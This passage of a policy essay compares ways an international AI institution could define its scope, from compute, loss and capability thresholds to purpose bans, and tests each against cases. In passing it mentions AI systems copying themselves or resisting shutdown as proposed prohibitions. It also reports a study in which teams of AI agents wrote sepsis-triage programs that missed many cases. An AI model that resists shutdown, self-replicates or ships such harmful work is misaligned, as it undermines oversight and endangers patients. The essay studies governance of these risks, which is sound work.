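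Their argument works for a voluntary slowdown among companies that want one. It is weaker support for making loss a treaty's only scope rule, because Kaplan's figures show that a model can become much more capable without getting near the loss limit. Loss would be more useful as one of several triggers, alongside capability tests for models whose later training had made them far more capable than their loss would suggest.

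### Testing unreleased models for other states

All of these measures require access to models that the public can't use. The best current example of outside access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

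According to Newsroom America, the study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The company's earlier threshold for automated research had also used a doubling as its example. This is one of the most consequential capability findings of the year, but it rests largely on evidence that outsiders can't check, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. American readers may trust METR anyway, but a Chinese official deciding whether to hold back a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to do so.

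Capacity is a problem too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In the spring the list had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A treaty body couldn't skip models like this, and it would need staff with skills that few people outside the leading companies have.

Loss would be the easiest measurement to share. Inspectors from two rival states could each bring sealed text to the developer's site, run the model on it and leave with only the score. They would need the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the treaty would have to require developers to keep it. Even the score alone reveals something about the developer. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

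Biological tests are much harder to share. The questions and a model's best answers could help someone build a weapon, so a government would hesitate to show them to a rival's inspectors. Leaving these tests to national regulators, as Trager and colleagues propose, would protect the secrets, but the other members would have to trust what a government reported about its own companies' most dangerous models.

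## Proposals for an international AI body and how each draws its scope

Governments have begun to ask for capability thresholds, although nobody has settled how rival states would test each other's models. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission call on companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. They call on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

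### A body that convenes states

The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and other countries can still join. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the largest AI powers that hadn't signed: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so the countries that signed can't by themselves bring the most important developers under a new institution.

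The Call does not define the threshold with a compute figure, a list of dangerous abilities or a test, and the signatories didn't say who would decide that a model had crossed it. They did specify that crossing it should lead to a meeting, which affects how exact the threshold has to be. Developers would fight over every borderline result if crossing the threshold stopped a training run, but a false alarm that only brings diplomats together for a few days does little harm, so the threshold can be low and fairly rough.

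In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) want governments to draw on their experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, from 2010 to 2018. The two precedents have very different triggers. Nuclear inspectors count material, treating eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while disease control relies on governments to report events.

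Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours if an outbreak meets at least two of four conditions: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported. Once notified, the WHO's Director-General can call a committee of experts. An AI body could use a similar system, with a short list of capabilities that must always be reported and a few conditions for judging everything else. A known weakness of the health rules is that governments sometimes report late because they expect travel bans. A government whose leading company has just made a breakthrough would have an even stronger reason not to report it.

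The threshold would also have to persuade the states that attend the meeting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to start from evidence that would convince policymakers a model justified a pause, and work backwards to a practical test. One hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. The trial's result would be hard to dismiss, but the trial could take longer than the time between two model releases.

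### Incidents as a trigger

Seven weeks later, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government has published. The signatories included Britain, France and Japan, which had not joined the September Call. Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States, China and India signed neither text, and Google did not sign the declaration.

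The Paris signatories said they were most concerned about cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. They promised to share information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm. Their only agreement on a permanent arrangement was to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

Incidents make a convenient trigger because states can agree that one has happened more easily than they can agree on what a model might do. By then, however, the damage may already be serious. Using early signs as the trigger helps, but somebody has to decide which signs count, and that reopens much of the argument about capability.

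The Paris text has the wider scope in one respect, because it includes developers' promise to be able to shut down their models during training and internal use. The Call's demand for "pre-deployment" testing might not cover a model that its developer never releases.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration lacks a means of enforcement. The criticism is fair, since signatories face no penalty for doing nothing. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, had made a similar complaint for the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, after world leaders spoke about AI at the UN in September. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

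### Treaty drafts with tiers

Researchers outside government have been much more specific. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use training compute to set their scope, and several have tiers, with heavier duties for developers whose models use more of it.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets a "Danger Threshold" and a higher "Moratorium Threshold". Between the two, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Tolga Bilge's draft would reserve larger training runs for a joint international laboratory and ban the largest. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want a joint laboratory, but they define their thresholds as levels of risk described in words.

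The most restrictive recent draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the institute proposes such strict limits because it thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

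| Draft | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP: safeguards and audits | Above 10<sup>24</sup>: moratorium |
| Bilge | Above 10<sup>23</sup>: joint laboratory only | Above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>: ban |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Above "tolerable" risk: joint laboratory only | "Unacceptable" risk: ban until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |
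| MIRI | Above 10<sup>22</sup>: advance report and monitoring | Above 10<sup>24</sup>: ban, with some exceptions |

These figures are far below those in national law. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so under Bilge's draft only the joint laboratory could have trained it. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing safe applications, but Meta could not train another model the size of Llama 3.1 70B. The Arc Institute would need an exception to train another DNA model on the scale of Evo 2. A technical body under the agreement could grant exceptions, with oversight, for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

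The ceilings are this low mainly because training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 10<sup>24</sup> in about 31 months. A ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> alone would therefore block it only until then.

MIRI's draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient or otherwise speed up dangerous capabilities. This adds a second scope rule, which applies to ideas. The draft is right that a compute ceiling won't last without some limit of this kind, but the research limit would be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they can hardly detect three researchers working at a whiteboard, and the same mathematics may be useful for weather forecasting.

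Chips are easier to monitor than training runs. Under MIRI's draft, owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of rated speed, 16 H100s do about 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, they would take 18 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about five years to reach the ban at 10<sup>24</sup>. An owner below the chip limit could therefore break the reporting rule undetected but would struggle to break the ban.

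The proposals differ on who would revise the thresholds. Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year. To hold capability steady at the sixfold rate, the states would have to cut their threshold by five-sixths at every meeting, and a state with a company just below the threshold would object each time. MIRI would leave revisions to the technical body that grants exceptions. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds as a first filter, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months, which in practice means leaving the revisions to a committee of experts.

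Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder scheme with a single compute threshold. Auditors would examine any model above it, along with the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. These institutes already have staff, and the Paris signatories also want to build on the network. The difficult case is when the institute in the developer's own country is satisfied and the others aren't.

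Thresholds described in words don't need yearly revision, because a term like "unacceptable risk" doesn't become outdated. But they leave the decision to whoever applies them. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the European Union listed criteria for judging the risk of frontier models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, these included capabilities, safeguards, foreseeable misuse, deployment context and reach. The criteria are sensible, but two inspectors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to stop a model. More than two years later, the leaders who signed the September Call still had no threshold to include in it.

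Even the word "superintelligence" has become unreliable as a boundary. An American order of September 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" as all AI, so the term as used there sets no higher threshold. The Commerce Department's announcement of its November rule on rented chips also used the phrase "American Super Intelligence Technology", although the rule concerns ordinary data centres. A treaty banning "superintelligence" would need its own definition, because without one an American official could point to a definition that includes spam filters.

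### Prohibited uses and behaviours

Other campaigners would start with prohibitions. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures urged governments to agree on enforceable ones by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had not done so.

Some of the campaign's examples concern uses of AI, such as letting it control nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern a system's behaviour, such as copying itself without permission or resisting shutdown. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* notes that the organisers offered these only as examples. They were firmer about structure, calling for a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to provide oversight.

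A ban on a particular use of AI needs no capability threshold. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This applies to crude programs as much as to frontier models, and a crude program might be more dangerous in that role. The two governments could accept the agreement because neither had to open its laboratories to inspection, but without inspection neither can check that the other is complying.

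A ban on a behaviour applies later than a capability threshold does. Under a ban on self-replication, the developer of a model that can copy itself breaks the rule only when the model does so, and by then it may be too late to recall every copy. A cautious treaty would therefore require developers to show in advance that a model won't copy itself, which means running tests and deciding which models to test. The organisers seem to recognise this, since they want all advanced AI providers to be accountable to "shared thresholds". Like the September signatories, they left governments to set the thresholds.

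Prohibitions also don't suit some harms. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns of mass unemployment as well as engineered pandemics. A state can forbid work on a pathogen, but unemployment would result from millions of lawful decisions by employers.

### Bringing in the United States and China

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Restraint is rational when each country would rather stop together than win a race that might end in disaster. If each instead does better by racing whatever the other does, both will race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Even when both would rather stop together, a country will hold back only if it can see that its rival is holding back, so the scope rule needs a trigger that a rival can observe.

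Their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, places limits on the process of developing and deploying frontier AI. Martin and Kelly think states can constrain that process in ways that others can verify, report and audit. A rule about process would apply well before release, when inspectors could still examine a company's training plan and chips, and it wouldn't have to wait for a final assessment of what the model can do. But it still needs a definition of "frontier", because otherwise every university with a small cluster would have to keep the same records as OpenAI.

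Neither the United States nor China is ready to apply a capability threshold. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* looks at planned talks between the two countries on AI safety and finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation and no Chinese body has clear authority to judge frontier risks. Even if negotiators agreed on a threshold, it isn't clear who would report that a model had crossed it.

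At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. It would cover the states that join and would have no capability threshold for models. Chinese officials described its work as cooperation on innovation, help for countries that lag behind, and coordination of national rules. An action plan that China published at the same time includes risk testing and "tiered" management of AI, but does not define the tiers.

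That scope is broad, and the organisation would have little power. This suits a government that wants influence among developing countries without accepting inspectors at home, though many of those countries also need the help. A Kenyan ministry that can't get computing power may find access to chips more urgent than a treaty on superintelligence. The September signatories asked that oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI.

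The British plan would work through the G20, the group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. In a speech on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The best argument for this route is that all six absentees Stanciuc listed in September are in the G20. But the group has no treaty or inspectors, so members could weaken the Compact or ignore it.

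Burnham has not proposed a numerical threshold. The phrase "human control" seems to cover every AI system, even a thermostat, which few people would want independently checked. Burnham also warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. A drafter could turn that into a capability threshold, since several companies already have one for automated AI research. Independent checks would then begin at a defined point, although most of the evidence would be in the developer's own records.

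The initiatives may yet be linked. Norway's prime minister heads the list of signatories to the September Call. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), British and Norwegian ministers agreed on 12 November to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce cooperation. The statement creates no legal obligations.

The American government has backed self-regulation. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that company executives and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen criticizes the arrangement, but those terms would leave an international institution without an American regulator to work through.

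### Designs that mix domains and thresholds

Drafters can combine several scope rules, as the EU AI Act does. It bans certain practices, such as social scoring, whatever system is used. It puts strict duties on AI in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models regardless of use, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk. The compute figure helps identify those models.

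The code of practice then adds specific hazards. Developers who sign it and have models in the heavier tier must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. Compute therefore determines which developers must investigate, and the list of hazards sets the minimum they must cover. This order is sensible because a model is examined before anyone has to prove that it is dangerous in a particular field.

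The Act also connects its two parts. A firm that repurposes a general-purpose system for use in one of the sensitive areas, such as sorting job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider of high-risk AI. The original developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to meet their own duties.

The European Commission can add a use within the eight areas, or revise the compute figure, by delegated act, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation, which is slower. An international version of this system would need a body like the Commission, with power to bind members even when they vote against a change. Few states outside Europe have accepted such an arrangement.

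Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticises both use-based and model-based rules. Use-based rules apply first to the customer, but they also burden developers because compliance costs put customers off. Model-based rules have the wrong target, since a powerful system may combine several models with other software and a great deal of computing power. Both points are sound. A mixed design reduces the second problem, because an authority that examines a finished hiring system, for example, may notice a danger created by the combination. But this works only in the listed areas, so nobody would have to submit a system for writing malware to a sector regulator.

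A framework convention sets its scope in stages. States first sign a broad treaty with general aims, then negotiate protocols with specific duties, which each state can choose whether to join. The most successful example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which required little beyond research and cooperation. Two years later, its Montreal Protocol set limits on named chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol also lets its members tighten the limits on a chemical already on its list without ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can make the change, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries. The change then binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI protocol could likewise let members lower a compute threshold by vote, while a new kind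 of trigger, such as pretraining loss, would bind only the states that ratified it.

The protocols may never be adopted, or the important states may stay out. The United States joined the 1992 climate convention and signed its Kyoto Protocol but never ratified the protocol. The ozone treaties had the advantage that companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, but no company has a safe substitute that does everything a frontier model does.

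In 2024, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick proposed a "regime complex" for AI, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Something like it already exists. The Council of Europe has a convention, the UN has its panel and Dialogue, the G7 has a code of conduct, and the safety institutes have their network. Each has its own scope rule, and most lack a trigger that would oblige a developer to do anything.

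One proposal can also combine several bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, proposes national regulators monitored by a new International AI Agency, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement that would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The agency would cover training runs based on their compute, while the agreement would cover shipments based on the hardware in them. Because the two would do different jobs, a state couldn't escape one by appealing to the other. The chips agreement would work only while a few countries control the supply.

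### Narrow or broad, one body or several

One argument for a narrow mandate is that governments are more likely to agree to it. A government can estimate what it gives up if an institution may inspect only very large training runs, but not if the mandate is "AI", which covers both tax software and air defence. A narrow mandate also limits abuse. An inspector with authority over biological risk has no grounds to read a company's sales plans, and an institution with no mandate over speech can't help a government suppress criticism.

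A broad scope alone doesn't keep states from joining, though. The UN climate convention covers almost every activity that burns fuel, and nearly every country has joined because it requires so little of them. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp wrote in 2020 that a central AI body faces a choice between having many members and having strict rules. A charter could partly avoid this choice by giving the institution a broad right to study and discuss AI, and a much narrower right to inspect it.

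A narrow rule can also be abused. Drafters can set a compute threshold just above what one country's companies use and just below what a rival's use. They can also leave hacking tools they want to keep off a short list of hazards. Published criteria and votes by the full membership help, but the strongest states may have more influence over the wording of a narrow rule than over anything else.

Supporters of a broad mandate worry mostly that a narrow one would leave gaps. An AI body whose mandate lists four hazards might have no power over a fifth, much as the WHO had none over the legality of nuclear weapons. Compute thresholds leave a different gap. Scholefield and colleagues exclude risks to the labour market and global inequality from their review because the proposals they discuss don't directly apply to those risks. That choice seems right for a safety treaty, but a country that cares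 mostly about jobs would have little reason to join one.

Drafters can reduce gaps without giving the institution a mandate over everything. The charter could require staff to report any serious danger from a model they are already examining, even if that danger is not on the list, but give them no new power to punish and leave members to decide what to do. Governments might still object, since a public warning can harm a company as much as a fine.

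If there are several bodies, states can also forum shop, which means taking an issue to whichever institution will give the answer they want. In the 1980s the United States and its allies moved intellectual property negotiations from the UN's specialised agency to the trade talks, where they could threaten sanctions. Similarly, a government that disliked a safety body's view of its leading company could seek a more favourable view from a trade or standards body.

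But moving an issue to another treaty or body sometimes helps. HFCs are gases that warm the climate but don't damage the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol covered them. In 2016 states nevertheless agreed to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, because it had working institutions and the climate talks were slow. If an AI institution became deadlocked, as the working group on biological weapons has been, a second body could keep part of the work going.

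A single body for everything would spare developers repeated tests and give governments one place to send warnings. But if its charter required consensus, one member could hold up all its work. Dividing responsibility by task, as Belfield does, creates fewer overlaps than dividing it by hazard, since the same model can pose every hazard.

Timing may settle some of these arguments. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The convention did not cover how to run reactors safely, and states took another eight years to adopt a treaty on that.

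## Seven cases tested against each way of drawing scope

Advocates of a scope rule tend to illustrate it with cases that suit it. It is fairer to run the same cases through every rule. The seven cases below are tested against six rules:

- a sector mandate, under which separate bodies oversee civilian AI in fields such as aviation, medicine and consumer products
- a purpose test, which bans making or using AI for prohibited ends such as biological weapons or attacks on hospitals
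- a control list, which requires permission to export listed chips and unpublished model weights
- a compute threshold, which requires declarations and safety tests for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations
- a capability threshold, which applies once tests show a stated level of ability in biology, hacking or AI research, even if the developer never releases the model
- a mixed rule, which lets an institution examine any AI that bears on biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and makes the examination automatic above 10<sup>25</sup> operations

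The purpose test would bind armies, as the weapons conventions do, while the other rules leave out AI that a government builds for its own military.

### A novice with a dangerous pathogen

Many people fear that a general-purpose model will help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists this first among its examples of dangerous capabilities. The evidence has changed quickly since. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. About 5 percent of those with access to language models finished the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold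 for significantly helping people with basic training.

If the novice works at home with an ordinary account, no sector body has reason to be involved. A purpose test bans the project but not the model, and the police may not get evidence of intent, such as chat records or orders for materials, until it is too late. A control list matters only if the developer sends unpublished weights abroad.

A compute threshold can bring the model into scope before release, using the developer's training records. That probably works for the largest models, although Kaplan's figures for Claude show that a very capable model may need less compute than legislators assumed. A capability threshold also applies before release, however efficiently the developer trained the model, but the result depends on who has to prove what. A treaty that required proof of uplift would have left the models in the 2025 trial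 out of scope, although several developers had already added safeguards that year because they couldn't rule uplift out.

Under the mixed rule, any model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations automatically gets a biology test, and inspectors can also test a smaller model if they have reason to worry about it.

### A small model that designs viruses

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used the institute's Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses attack *E. coli* and are harmless to people. The researchers hope similar viruses could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

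One of the models they used, Evo 1, has about 7 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion units of DNA. The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

That is about 800 times less than the European threshold and well under the 10<sup>23</sup> that President Biden's order set for biological models. MIRI's draft treaty, which requires reporting from 10<sup>22</sup>, would have narrowly included it. But GPT-3 was trained with thirty times that much compute in 2020, so an institution with such a low threshold would spend most of its time on harmless models.

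A capability threshold based on general benchmarks would miss Evo 1, because the model can't answer questions in English. A biology test might catch it, but the only conclusive test is to build a genome the model designed and see whether it works, which takes weeks in a laboratory. Someone would first have to decide that this model, out of hundreds of academic ones, was worth testing.

Medicines regulators would examine a treatment made with Evo 1 but not the model itself. The model passes the purpose test because curing infections is a peaceful purpose. The control list doesn't apply because the Arc Institute published the weights.

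Under the mixed rule, the hazard mandate gives inspectors authority over a biological model of any size, but developers would have to declare such models so that inspectors know about them. The best evidence might be the training data, which is easier to describe than the model's abilities. For example, inspectors could ask developers to list any viruses in the data that infect people. Evo 1's data contained none, and most university laboratories could also answer "none" and continue their work.

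### A model that works only inside its developer

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the company's own estimate of how far its models had taken over building their successors. METR then spent 11 weeks examining whether this was speeding Anthropic up, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

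Most of the rules don't cover this case. AI research has no safety regulator of its own, improving a product is a lawful purpose, and the model never leaves the company. American export law can treat a foreign employee's access as an export, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic did, but that has little to do with the danger. The compute threshold may cover the model during training, but it would not show whether the model was speeding up research.

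The capability threshold is the rule designed for this case, but events in November 2026 exposed a problem with it. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the card covers one model, while the filing relies on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

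On 10 November, a treaty that imposed duties on "any model above the threshold" would therefore have applied to nothing, while one that imposed them on any company above it would have applied to Anthropic.

The evidence also comes late, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over. Zinner notes that the October version of Anthropic's filing warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and that a later version added that this had already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, just under the threshold of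 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't reached it in July. An inspector would have had to decide from this evidence whether the company had crossed the threshold.

Drafters would also have to say precisely what must double, because a threshold of "twice" would come into force much earlier if it referred to researchers' productivity instead of the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if total progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, training methods must be improving roughly two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better methods, labour must then rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra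 puts the necessary boost to labour at perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests other measures: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee their actions, and how the lab divides its computing power. A trigger based on these would apply to the lab as a whole and wouldn't depend on testing any one model. The mixed rule could include this trigger under loss of control, provided the charter covers internal use.

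### Cyberattacks with cheap open models

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers take software that security firms use to test clients' defences and connect it to cheap open models, or to closed models through illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October incident that compromised the European Commission. The AI agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools provided nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

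That last finding is a problem for a capability threshold. If the attackers' tools provide no new ability, a threshold low enough to cover the models would also cover many ordinary programming assistants. Compute thresholds also miss many of these models, such as DeepSeek's V3, which is well below the threshold. The attack software has no training compute. The Wassenaar control list has had entries for intrusion software since 2013, but it generally exempts anything the public can download, including open weights.

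A purpose test bans the attacks, as criminal law already does. Investigators then have to find the attackers, who may live in a country that won't help.

The sector mandate is useful here even though it can't stop an attack, because bank, hospital and energy regulators can require the organisations they oversee to fix known weaknesses. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. It adds that these attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, but future software may be stealthier.

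The mixed rule covers the case because its list of hazards includes cyberattacks. That coverage has limited value for an open model, because inspectors who examine the model after its release can warn people about it but can't recall it. Inspectors could do more about the illegal resellers, because a developer can check who is buying access to a closed model and shut suspicious accounts.

### A commercial model in military use

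The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Another federal court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional the month before.

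Claude is a commercial product, so compute thresholds, capability thresholds and the mixed rule can all cover it before the Pentagon gets it. But the two sides were arguing about how soldiers and officials would use the model. A laboratory safety test can show whether Claude identifies vehicles correctly, but not whether an officer will let it choose targets without human approval. A civilian sector mandate excludes military use, and a control list doesn't apply to a sale within one country.

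Only the purpose test covers the subject of the dispute, and only for uses that states had agreed to ban. States have not agreed to a general ban on autonomous weapons. Domestic mass surveillance would be even harder to cover, because governments rarely accept foreign supervision of their own security services. In both cases, the evidence would be classified.

In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A government that sees an American supplier's influence as a security risk would probably not welcome an international inspector with access to the same model.

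### Teams that act less safely than one agent

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending everyone else home at $500 each brought the average to at least $1,445.

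In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a more capable model may make a team's behaviour better or worse relative to a single agent, depending on the task.

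On the sepsis task, a single agent's safety score was about 24 points higher than a team's across the five models. Much of this gap arose because agents in teams kept to their own part of the work. The gap shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Whether an agent did this explained less of the gap on the news task. The most reliable remedy was appointing one agent as safety lead and giving every agent a written safety specification.

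A medical regulator could catch the bad sepsis programs without knowing anything about teams, by running each finished program on patient records and counting the missed cases before any hospital used it. The sector mandate therefore covers this case better than any rule about models, but the advantage is limited to regulated fields. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for clients with ethically dubious aims, and no safety regulator reads such proposals.

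A compute or capability threshold might bring the underlying model into scope, but inspectors would normally test it alone. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that an operator can't forecast a team's behavior from such tests. An institution could test teams too, though it would have to choose among many arrangements of roles and tools. The study used only Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

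A purpose test doesn't cover this case, since none of the agents was pursuing a prohibited end. The control list doesn't cover it either, nor does the hazard mandate in the mixed rule, because missed sepsis isn't one of the mandate's hazards.

### Companion chatbots

A chatbot doesn't need unusual abilities to harm people who depend on it for company. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of them, or roughly 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate isn't evidence that ChatGPT caused their distress, but at this scale even rare bad responses could affect many people. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after the deaths of teenagers who had confided in the companies' chatbots.

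Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. An authority can enforce these rules using complaints, company records and its own test conversations, without knowing the model's training compute.

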